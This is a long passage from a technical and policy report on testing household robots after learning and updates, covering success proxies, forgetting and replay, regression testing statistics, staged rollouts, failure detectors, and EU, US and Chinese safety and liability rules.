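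#### Proxies for success and their privacy cost

Since direct labels are rare, testers have to use proxies, which are easier measurements that tend to go with success or failure.

| Proxy | What it misses or confuses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions by people at home | Failures that nobody saw | Low: a count for each chore |
| Repeated requests and redone work | People who give up; changes of mind | Moderate: a record of what people asked for |
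| Task time and number of grasps | Quick, confident mistakes | Low, but shows when people are out |
| Alarms from a failure detector | Whatever the detector misses | Low if only the alarms leave the robot |
| Before-and-after photos | Damage outside the picture | High |
| Full video with sound | Little, if someone reviews it | Very high |
| Satisfaction ratings | Failures that owners forgive | Low |

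Redone work is the only one of these likely to reveal a change in what people want. If the robot puts the mugs on the top shelf and somebody moves them down every evening, the sensor readings will all be normal and the photo will show a tidy shelf.

Photos and video give the strongest evidence, but consent and contracts don't always keep them private. SMARTmania recounts that in 2020, development versions of a Roomba photographed testers' homes to collect training data. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures and shared some in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and iRobot and the labelling company called the sharing a breach of contract.

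Current products give owners some control over the data they share. Owners of iRobot's robots can choose image by image whether to contribute pictures of obstacles. 1X promises that NEO works without data sharing, although SMARTmania reports that the robot sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers while working alone. 1X says it doesn't store this data. Blurring people in images still leaves letters on a table readable. Putting the bathroom off limits fully protects privacy there, but then the robot can't clean it or collect evidence in it.

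As a reasonable compromise, the robot could pick 20 finished tasks at random each month and ask the owner a question about each, such as "are the cups in the rack unbroken?", without sending any images. The robot has to choose the tasks at random because owners would otherwise tend to report the memorable failures. Twenty answers a month are too few to detect a small decline, but they show whether a proxy can be trusted. For example, if the log lists 20 successes and the owner finds four chipped cups, the log is missing failures.

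### Field data over months

Published long-term results are scarce, and the best come from simple robots or from outside private homes. iRobot's data from 425 runs in real households measure how well the maps were maintained, not how well the robots cleaned. Trials of assistance robots in older people's homes have often lasted only one to three weeks per household. No maker appears to have published month-by-month success rates for a robot with arms in private homes.

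*Lio* (2020) reports that a mobile robot with an arm, built for care facilities, completed 85.5% of its autonomous daily deliveries between 1 February and 8 May 2020. A care facility has staff who can help and wider corridors than most flats, so the same robot might do worse in a home. The figure is also an average over 14 weeks, so it could hide a fall from 95% in the first half to 76% in the second. A buyer should therefore ask a maker for results by month and by home.

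The maker also has to start recording early. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a review, recommends planning from the outset to log failed docking attempts, network drops, clock errors and recovery time. Recovery time matters to a family because it affects whether the robot can work in an empty home. Two robots might each get stuck once a week, but one might free itself in a minute while the other waits until somebody comes home.

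## Checking the robot after it learns or is updated

The monthly checks for drift work only while the robot's software stays the same. When the robot learns something or downloads a new version, some of its earlier test results no longer apply, and which ones depends on what changed.

| Change | Example | Who triggers it | Earlier results that no longer apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts in memory | "The mugs go on the lower shelf" | People in the home, or the robot itself | Tests of requests that use those facts |
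| Further training on demonstrations from one home | An operator shows the robot how to load a drawer dishwasher | The owner or the maker | All results for that policy, including other chores |
| Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts | The robot practises folding shirts | The maker | All results for that policy, including its speed and force |
| Retraining on data from many homes | A general update overnight | The maker | The policy's results in every home |
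| A new base model | Figure's switch from a ready-made VLM to a network trained on its own data | The maker or its supplier | Results for every model built on the old base |

Adding facts to a robot's memory changes the robot the least, because its networks stay the same, but it can still affect a test. Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks longer than ten minutes. If a robot with such a system remembers its earlier attempts, it may do better on the twentieth than on the first, so the attempts are not independent. The tester should clear the memory between attempts or report that it was on.

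The other four changes alter a network's parameters. A policy uses the same parameters for all its chores, so training it to load a drawer dishwasher can also change how it folds towels. Earlier results for separate programs, such as the mapping program, still apply if those programs connect to the new version the same way they did to the old one.

### How a robot learns from its own attempts

A policy that only imitates people can at best match its demonstrations. In *π\*0.6* (2025), Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence describe a method called Recap, which also trains a VLA on its own successes and failures:

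1. The robot attempts a chore many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. Engineers train a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the chore is done. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The value function's predictions show whether each movement brought the robot closer to success than expected. Movements above a set threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative".
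4. The policy trains on all the movements, together with their labels. When the robot later works, its instruction includes the label "positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that used to go with progress.

The measure in step 3 is called the advantage:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − N

N is the number of steps that have passed. The robot makes 50 movements a second, and Amin and colleagues used N = 50, or one second. If the value function predicts 600 remaining steps and one second later predicts 500, the advantage is 600 − 500 − 50 = 50, so the robot is one second ahead of the prediction. If the shirt slips and the prediction instead rises to 900, the advantage is −350.

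The engineers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

| Chore | What counted as success | Practice attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | Over 90% success, and 50% more items per hour |
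| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | One shirt in 500 seconds | 450, plus 287 with corrections | Failures roughly halved, shirts per hour more than doubled |
| Double espresso | All steps in 200 seconds, with no spill or dropped part | 414, plus 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, drinks per hour more than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | Box built, labelled and stacked in 600 seconds | 600, plus 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | About 90% success at folding and labelling, boxes per hour doubled |
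| One orange T-shirt | Folded in 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

These are the maker's own results, but they are specific and the gains are large. The orange T-shirt test is the narrowest because the shirt always started flat on the table, in a position the earlier policy often handled badly. The 97% result therefore shows that practice can remove one known mistake, not that the robot can fold any shirt.

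In the box task, the first round of practice raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes per hour, so a tester who measured only one of these would have misjudged that version.

The paper's measured tests used two arms on a fixed mount, not a robot moving around a home. The robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but this was a demonstration with no success rate. Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist model for each chore and report no test of whether practice at one chore harmed the others. They did at most two rounds, so the results don't show what happens after a year of monthly updates.

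A family couldn't easily run this kind of training. People had to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and one round of box practice took 960 attempts.

#### π0.7

A later model, π0.7, uses the records of earlier ones. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes training it on demonstrations and on robots' own attempts, including failures. Each recording is labeled with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part, so the model can learn from a clumsy attempt without treating it as a good one.

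Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that this single model performs as well as the company's specialist models. If so, a maker no longer needs a separate checkpoint for each chore, but every update affects all the chores. Operators can also request a certain speed or quality when the robot runs. A tester should record these settings and treat a change to them as an update, even if the checkpoint is the same.

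### Whether a robot forgets old chores

Training a network on new tasks can erase what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real robot arms. The researchers taught π0.5 five one-armed tasks in the order of the table's columns, using 500 demonstrations of each, and then tested it on all five. The scores give partial credit for completed steps.

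| Training method | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| One task after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

The robot remembered only the last task well unless some old recordings were mixed into the new training, a method called replay. The results were similar on five two-armed tasks, where the average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

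*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion. It compares two pretrained VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with smaller policies without pretraining, as each learns ten simulated LIBERO tasks in sequence. The table gives the average drop in success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Old data kept for replay | Pretrained VLAs | Smaller policies |
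|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 to 3 | 13 to 25 |
| 2% | about 10 to 20 | about 40 to 50 |

Without replay, however, the pretrained VLAs lost 56 to 76 points on the two groups of tasks where the researchers tested this. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations underestimate forgetting because their tasks are too similar and may overlap with the pretraining data. They also object that some studies set the scale of the movements using data from tasks the robot had yet to learn. These criticisms are fair, but the two studies agree that pretrained policies forget little with suitable replay and a great deal without it.

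Some of the lost skill is easy to recover. In the simulations, π0 regained its best earlier performance after retraining for 6% to 11% of the original number of steps. But the retraining used the full original data for the task, so this helps only a maker that kept the data. It also doesn't help an owner whose robot has just had a bad update.

#### When replay works

Zhu and colleagues found that replaying about ten recordings in total from the earlier one-armed tasks was enough to avoid an average drop in scores on those tasks. How often the training used the recordings mattered more. When 5% of training batches came from old recordings, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average. At 20% they didn't fall. At 50% the robot remembered the old tasks even better but learned new ones less well.

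The best setting depends on the mix of tasks. When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, the 20% setting no longer protected the two-armed ones. Zhu and colleagues had to raise the share to 30% and use two-armed recordings twice as often as one-armed ones. Even then, performance on earlier tasks fell by 2.7 points on average.

The scale of the movements also has to stay the same. Recalculating it for every new task spoiled the results, and the best method kept the scale from the first task. A tester should therefore check the scale row in the assumption register after every update.

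A maker can also train on everything at once, but this can make the robot worse at some tasks. In Zhu and colleagues' test, it raised the towel-folding score from 52 to 92 but lowered the button-pressing score from 100 to 33.3. Replay did better with the same number of training steps.

Low forgetting does not by itself mean a policy works well, because one that never learned a chore well has little to forget. In the simulations with 20% replay, a version of π0 without pretraining forgot nothing, but it averaged only 66% success, against 86% for the pretrained version.

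A robot can also lose general knowledge, and ordinary chore tests may miss the loss. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the image-and-text data that helps preserve this knowledge made no significant difference to performance on familiar tasks. A robot updated without this data might therefore pass every test that uses standard wording and still misunderstand an owner who describes things differently.

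### A regression suite for every release

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a maker runs on every new version to find anything that got worse. For a household robot it should contain:

- every chore that the maker advertises, in several homes that are absent from the training data
- reworded, impossible and nonsense instructions
- situations in which earlier versions failed
- hazards, such as a child-sized dummy in the robot's path

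The maker should check the success rate for each chore separately. Suppose an update raises a robot's average success rate across ten chores from 80% to 84%. One chore could still have fallen from 90% to 60% if the other nine improved by about 8 points each. A family that uses the robot mainly for that chore would consider the update a failure.

Confirming the average gain also takes more work than finding the fall. The number of attempts needed for each version is roughly

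n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The factor 7.85 gives a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. For 80% and 84%, n is about 1,450. At two minutes per attempt, testing both versions would take one robot about 97 hours.

For a fall from 90% to 60%, n is only about 30. But ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The maker can lower the error rate to 0.5% for each chore, which raises the factor to 13.3 and n to about 50. With 50 attempts at each of ten chores, or 500 per version, the maker could find a fall in one chore that would stay hidden in the average of 1,450 attempts.

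#### Matched starting conditions

The old and new versions should start from the same conditions, because a difficult towel then counts against both. Only the pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails reveal a difference. If the new version wins 8% of all pairs and the old one wins 4%, the new version is 4 points better. With d as the share of pairs that differ and δ as the gain, the number of pairs needed is

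n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For d = 0.12 and δ = 0.04, this comes to about 580 pairs instead of 1,450 attempts per version. The size of the reduction depends on how often the paired results agree. If the two versions' results were independent, d would be about 0.30 and pairing would not reduce the number of attempts needed.

#### How the Toyota Research Institute compares policies

Lin and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute published a careful comparison of their 89 policies. They ran the policies through 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts, with 50 simulated rollouts for each task and condition. They compared policies in pairs and limited the chance of any false difference within a set of comparisons to 5%. Their charts mark policies with letters, and two policies that share no letter differ significantly.

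Even this many rollouts are too few to detect small changes. Each policy had 650 rollouts across the 13 familiar tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 6 points near 80% success, before any correction for multiple comparisons. In the real-world language tests, each policy had 45 rollouts per setting. If each rollout were scored only as a success or failure, that would be enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 24 points or more, although Lin and colleagues used partial-credit scores, which contain more information.

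### Stopping a comparison early

If a new version keeps dropping plates, testers will want to stop before finishing 50 attempts. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first "significant" difference produces too many false findings. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false finding is about 14%, and with 20 checks it is about 25%.

A sequential test avoids this with a stricter rule that allows for repeated checks. In a simple version for matched pairs, the score starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 1.5 when only the old version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the new one does. If both succeed or both fail, the score stays the same. The tester rejects the new version if the score reaches 20.

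This works like a fair bet. If the versions are equally good, a differing pair is equally likely to favor either one, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. With a limit of 20, the tester can likewise check the score after every pair and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. For ten chores, a limit of 200 for each keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

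If the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the two versions' results are independent, the average number of pairs before rejection is:

| New version's success rate | Limit of 20 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 31 | about 53 |
| 20% | about 12 | about 20 |

The test takes about as long as a fixed one for a fall to 60%, but it stops a very bad version much sooner. The maker must also set a maximum number of pairs, because a test of two equally good versions could otherwise run forever. Reaching that maximum doesn't prove the new version is as good as the old one, since it may be slightly worse.

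### Releasing the new version in stages

Before a new version controls any customer's robot, the maker can run it alongside the old one. Both receive the same images and speech, but only the old version moves the robot. If the new detector labels a hearing aid "small toy", the robot won't act on that label and lose the hearing aid. This method suits speech and perception models well because the maker can compare their outputs directly.

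Silent running is a weaker test of a policy. The new policy processes only the situations that the old one gets into, so the test doesn't show how it would handle situations caused by its own mistakes. It can still reveal software crashes, slow responses and proposed movements that differ sharply from the old policy's.

The maker should next release the version to a few robots, then gradually to more. Suppose a fault appears only with a certain kind of tap, which 1% of homes have. A release to 100 randomly chosen homes has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a release to 300 has a 95% chance. Volunteers may have newer kitchens than most owners, so the maker should choose homes at random or make sure to include all the main types. It should also decide in advance which results will stop the release, such as one injury or a certain rise in interventions.

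Rollback means returning to the old version when the new one fails. The maker has to restore all the parts that depend on each other, because an old policy may not work with the output of a new sentence encoder, and an old detector threshold may not suit a new policy. The maker should rehearse the rollback on a test robot first. Rollback doesn't undo what the new version already did, such as storing a wrong fact about where the medicines go.

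After an update, owners can do a smaller version of these checks by repeating the monthly reference task, playing the 20 recorded requests and watching the robot do their most important chore. If they can choose when updates install, a Saturday morning is better than the night before a week away because it leaves time for these checks.

### Updating the failure detector too

A new policy can make its failure detector unreliable, even if the policy is better. Detectors such as SAFE and VLA-FAIL use the policy's internal activations, and retraining can change these without visibly changing the robot's behaviour. Suppose an activation averaged 5 in the old policy, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and averages 7 in the new one. An ordinary successful attempt now scores (7 − 5)²/0.5² = 16 on VLA-FAIL's measure, where 1 used to be typical, so the detector could raise false alarms constantly. More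 dangerously, it could miss real failures, because these may now produce activations that it classifies as normal.

| Detector | What it needs after a policy update |
|---|---|
| SAFE | Retraining on the new policy's successes and failures, then a new threshold |
| VLA-FAIL | New averages and variances for the activations, then new thresholds |
| ActProbe | A test on new failures, retraining if it does badly, and a new threshold |
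| STAC | A new threshold, and a check that the plans still overlap in the same way |
| VLM on video | A test on the new policy's failures |

The regression suite can supply much of the data. If the new version succeeds in 84% of 500 attempts, the maker gets 420 successes and 80 failures. It can retrain the detector on some of these attempts and use the rest to set and test the threshold. The threshold will be right for customers' homes only if the attempts resemble what happens there. The maker should then release the policy and the detector as one package with a single version number.

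### When a robot trains on its own mistakes

Makers can use data from robots in homes for the next version, but the data depends on how those robots behave. Physical Intelligence warns that a policy trained simply to copy its past behaviour would keep making the same mistakes. Recap and π0.7 avoid this by labelling good and bad behaviour, so their results depend on accurate labels.

An operator's rescues can distort the success labels used in training. Suppose a robot can pick up a wine glass by the rim, which works 40% of the time, or by the stem, which works 80% of the time. The glass slips slowly from a rim grip, so a watching operator saves 80% of the glasses that slip, but it slips from a stem grip too suddenly for the operator to save any. If the log counts every unbroken glass as a success, the rim grip appears to work 88% of the time (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80), compared with 80% for the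 stem grip. Training would then favour the rim grip, and in an empty home the robot would drop more than half the glasses. This is another reason to log every rescue as a failure.

Recap treats every correction by an operator as a good movement. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts' corrections vary in quality. An operator who hurries at the end of a shift could teach the robot to put plates down hard.

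Recap's value function also favours speed, because every extra step counts against the robot. Amin and colleagues had people rate several aspects of quality before counting an attempt as a success. But if the raters work from video and can't see a chip on the underside of a plate, rough handling that saves time would look like an improvement.

The choice of training data creates another feedback loop. When families stop using the robot for a chore such as laundry, the next version has less laundry data to learn from. The maker can break this loop by paying for laundry practice in its own test homes.

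For each round of practice, Amin and colleagues retrained the policy from the original pretrained checkpoint instead of the latest version, and found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. The new data can still contain old mistakes. Recap also reuses evaluation attempts as practice data, so a robot may improve in the places where it practises without improving elsewhere. Detecting this would require testing the robot in homes kept out of the training data.

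When a bad habit appears, the maker needs to find its source. Agia developed a method that estimates which training demonstrations contributed most to a policy's successes and failures. If a new version starts gripping glasses by the rim, the maker could use such a method to look for the demonstrations it learned this from, remove them and train again.

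## What law and safety standards require

European law will soon require makers to do some of these checks, mainly on the software that protects people from the robot. The rules will be much stricter for a model that stops the arm when a child comes close than for one that folds towels. The table shows the status of the main laws and standards in December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies | Must the maker name the models? | State their limits? | Monitor them in use? | Reassess after learning or an update? |
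|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Only software needed for safe operation | Yes, to authorities, where sensor data controls safety | Partly, through logs of safety decisions | Yes, if an outside body certified the robot and the change may affect its conformity |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products | From 2 August 2028 | Yes, to authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the first assessment covered the change |
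| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Software components, but perhaps not trained models | Only for cybersecurity | Only for security flaws | Yes, if the change affects cybersecurity or the robot's purpose |
| Product Liability Directive | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No | No, but a missing warning can make the maker liable | No | No, but the maker is liable for harm from a defective update |
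| ISO 13482 and UL 3300 | Voluntary | No | Limits of use, not of each model | No | Depends on the certifier |

### Machine or household appliance?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and replaces a 2006 directive. It may not cover household robots, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so it is radio equipment, but the regulation doesn't define "household appliance".

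The European Commission's guide to the old directive classifies vacuum cleaners as household appliances and gardening machines as machinery. On that reading, the new regulation covers a robot lawn mower but not a robot vacuum. A humanoid is harder to classify because it does the work of several appliances but also walks, climbs stairs and carries things near people. If the maker also sells the robot to care homes, the exclusion doesn't apply to that version because it isn't for domestic use.

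An excluded robot would not have to meet the detailed requirements for learning machines, but it still has to be safe. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which fills gaps left by more specific laws, lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when assessing safety.

### When the robot's AI is high-risk

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or itself a product under one of the listed EU product laws, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

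For machinery, the second condition depends on a short list in the Machinery Regulation, which includes machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The maker of such a machine needs a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state. The notified body assesses only the systems that perform the safety function. If a learned person detector stops the arm, the notified body has to examine the detector, but not the policy that folds the towels.

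A maker can therefore avoid this assessment by using conventional programs and sensors for the safety functions. This design is defensible because a simple stop system is easier to test than a neural network. But the robot may still run a large learned policy, which its maker may assess itself, so no one outside the company would have to check, for example, how often the policy drops hot coffee.

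The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. The term could cover only models that keep learning after the sale, or also models that finished training beforehand, a question raised in a vendor's blog (Cristal Standards, 2025). The narrower reading has some support in the text, which requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, because a fixed checkpoint doesn't evolve in that sense. But the regulation doesn't expressly limit the term to learning after the sale, and a detector that stays fixed for a month until a retrained version replaces it is a borderline case.

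The European Commission's new guide may settle this, but it isn't ready and won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four chapters of its guide by 11 November 2026, and its editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

#### What counts as a safety component

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. The Omnibus explains that AI meant only for convenience or automation has no safety function.

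The second half of the definition could still cover a household policy. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* describes the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, which predates the final Omnibus. In one example, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. By the same logic, a policy that controls a robot carrying boiling pans is a safety component, even if its maker doesn't call it one. The policy would be high-risk only if the robot also needed an outside assessment.

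If the robot is an appliance with a radio, the second condition depends on the Radio Equipment Directive. The directive lets makers assess electrical and physical safety themselves, but requires a notified body for some other matters, such as protection of personal data, when the maker hasn't fully applied the official standards. It is unclear whether that requirement would make a policy for carrying boiling pans high-risk, because the notified body would assess data protection, not the risk of burns. William Fry reports the Commission's draft view that choosing self-assessment where standards allow it doesn't remove high-risk status.

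#### How the Omnibus changed the dates

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems, the duties start on 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and reports of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until they apply, a learning machine has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules.

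If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a robot before the deadline for the AI Act's high-risk duties, it can keep selling that design afterwards without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. A new base model would probably count as one, but the Omnibus sets no threshold for smaller changes, such as monthly retraining on new recordings.

### What makers must record and monitor

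The Machinery Regulation requires a robot to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make this information easily accessible at all times. An owner could therefore see whether the person detector had changed overnight, but might not see a change to the towel-folding policy, because the robot can be safe without it. Where applicable, users must also be able to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment they need.

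The rest of the documentation is for authorities. If sensor data controls an autonomous machine's safety, the maker's technical file must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, the data, and how the system was developed, tested and validated. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years. The robot must keep a record of each new version of its safety software for five years, and a robot with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on its safety decisions for one year.

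Several requirements fit household robots awkwardly:

- A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is clear for a welding arm in a cage, but hard to apply to a robot that accepts any spoken request.
- Nothing that a machine holds may fall. Taken literally, a humanoid that drops a plate breaks the rule. The regulation accepts that the state of the art may make a requirement impossible to meet, in which case the maker has to get as close as it can.
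- A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, even while a remote operator is moving a kettle.
- After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors. The regulation also allows a stop with the power on if the machine monitors it, which a two-legged robot will need to avoid falling.

The AI Act requires more. Makers of high-risk systems must document how they built them, including any pretrained models from other companies and how they changed those models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. This documentation would give only the authorities answers to many of the questions in a tester's inventory.

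Makers must also collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for this plan. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, Article 15 requires its maker to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The article doesn't mention robots or operators, but makers should look for loops like the one in the wine-glass example, where an operator's rescues made the worse grip look better.

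### Liability for updates and lists of components

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives makers a financial reason to test their robots, though it doesn't require any particular test. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive treats software as a product, and a court deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning.

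Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. For example, if a maker's update causes a robot to spill coffee on a child, the maker can't escape liability by proving that the robot's original policy was safe.

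The injured family still has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. An owner's log would help, especially a dated record of versions and failures. The robot's safety logs would help more, but the Machinery Regulation requires them "exclusively" for authorities checking conformity. A maker might argue that the family therefore can't use them in its lawsuit, though a court could disagree.

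The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires a maker to produce a software bill of materials that covers at least a product's main software components, but not to publish it. The act defines software as computer code, and a trained model is mostly a file of numbers, so a maker could argue that its models don't belong on the list.

### What the safety standards test

The standards for household robots deal mostly with hazards that a laboratory can assess by measuring quantities such as force, speed, stopping distance and stability. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, covers robots that fetch and carry in homes. Its 2014 edition requires makers to treat wrong autonomous decisions and navigation errors as hazards, but it gives no method for estimating how a trained policy will perform in homes outside its training data. ISO has been revising the standard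 to cover service robots more generally, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

UL 3300, from the American standards body UL, covers consumer and commercial service robots. It mainly addresses fire, electric shock and injuries from movement. A certificate is good evidence that the battery and motors are safe, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot will put a metal bowl in the microwave.

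Neither standard was originally written for robots that balance on two legs. ISO 25785-1, still being drafted in 2025, covers robots that must actively keep their balance, but only in industrial settings. A humanoid could therefore meet it for warehouse work without showing that it can fall safely near a toddler.

The physical tests remain useful despite these limits. A cap on hand force works whichever policy is running, and a tester can confirm it with a force gauge. But the cap can't prevent harm from actions that need little force, such as handing someone the wrong medicine.

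### The United States and China

No US federal law requires household robots to get general approval before sale. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of learning of it, and the commission can seek a recall. UL certification is voluntary at the federal level, though shops and insurers may ask for it.

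China requires safety certification for some household appliances, including vacuum cleaners. Its national standard for personal care robots, GB/T 36530, follows ISO 13482 and is voluntary. Neither country's general product rules require a maker to retest a household robot's policy after each update.

### A certified robot receives a new base model

Suppose a maker sells a two-armed, wheeled robot in the EU. The robot counts as machinery, and a notified body has certified its learned person detector, which stops the arms when someone comes within 40 cm. In autumn 2028, the maker sends all its robots a new base model, which changes both the detector and the policy.

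| Law | Who must act | What they must do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | The maker | Tell the notified body and obtain additional approval if the change may affect conformity | Whether robots already in homes must wait for that approval |
| Machinery Regulation | The notified body | Examine the change and run the tests it considers necessary | How many tests are enough for a learned detector |
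| AI Act | The Commission, before 2 August 2028 | Add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Whether they will include a procedure for changes fixed in advance |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The maker | Update the component list and check whether the change affects cybersecurity | Whether the base model belongs on the list |
| Product Liability Directive | The maker and perhaps the model's supplier | Compensate people whom a defect injures | How a court will trace an injury to one model |

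The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A manufacturer plans its own updates, so it could argue that none of them ever qualifies. The definition doesn't specify whether the manufacturer must have planned the change before the sale.

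As a second check, the certificate's holder must report every modification that may affect conformity, planned or not. But a certificate covers a type of robot, and the rules mainly govern robots that the maker is about to sell. It is unclear from the text whether the maker needs approval before it changes the 5,000 robots already in people's homes, so the cautious course is to get approval first. If the maker has reason to believe that those robots no longer comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them.

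The maker might also try to separate the models. If the update changed only the policy, the certified detector would be the same as before. That doesn't settle the matter, because the detector's protection depends on how fast the arms move. An arm moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, travels this far before it stops:

distance = vt + v²/(2a)

An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second stops in about 21 cm if its reaction time is 0.3 seconds and it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre a second it needs 55 cm, so it could hit a child detected at 40 cm. If the new policy moves the arms faster, the maker should report it even though the detector hasn't changed. A speed limit in the controller that the policy can't override would avoid the problem.

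If a care home, rather than the maker, installs a model and the change counts as a substantial modification, the care home takes on the manufacturer's duties for that robot. These duties don't apply to an owner who makes the same change at home for personal use.

If the AI Act instead applied directly to the robot as a high-risk appliance, its maker would need a new conformity assessment for any base model change that affected compliance or altered the robot's purpose, unless the first assessment had covered that change. A plan that promised only "better base models" would probably be too vague to qualify for this exception.

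### Reassessment and changes approved in advance

Makers reasonably object to a new assessment for every update. A company that retrains monthly would need 12 approvals a year. A slow approval can also leave a known fault in people's homes, which is worse than a small risk from the correction. The EU has accepted part of the general complaint about burden, acknowledging in the Omnibus that delays to standards and to national assessment arrangements made compliance harder than expected.

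How long retesting takes depends on what needs retesting. If a person detector detects a dummy on all 300 of its approaches, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate under those conditions is below about 1%. At one minute each, the approaches take five hours, a modest amount of time for a monthly update. Retesting every chore in many homes would take far longer, but European law doesn't clearly require that.

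Approving changes in advance avoids much of the delay. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its maker specified and documented at the initial assessment. Similarly, since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application.

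Such a plan could let the maker retrain the person detector on new images if the cameras, the stopping distance and the maximum arm speed stay the same and the new version passes the dummy test. The plan should compare each version with the one that the notified body certified, not the previous one. If each monthly update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, a detector that started at 99% could fall to 87% in a year without violating the plan. The plan should not cover a new base model, because too much changes at once.

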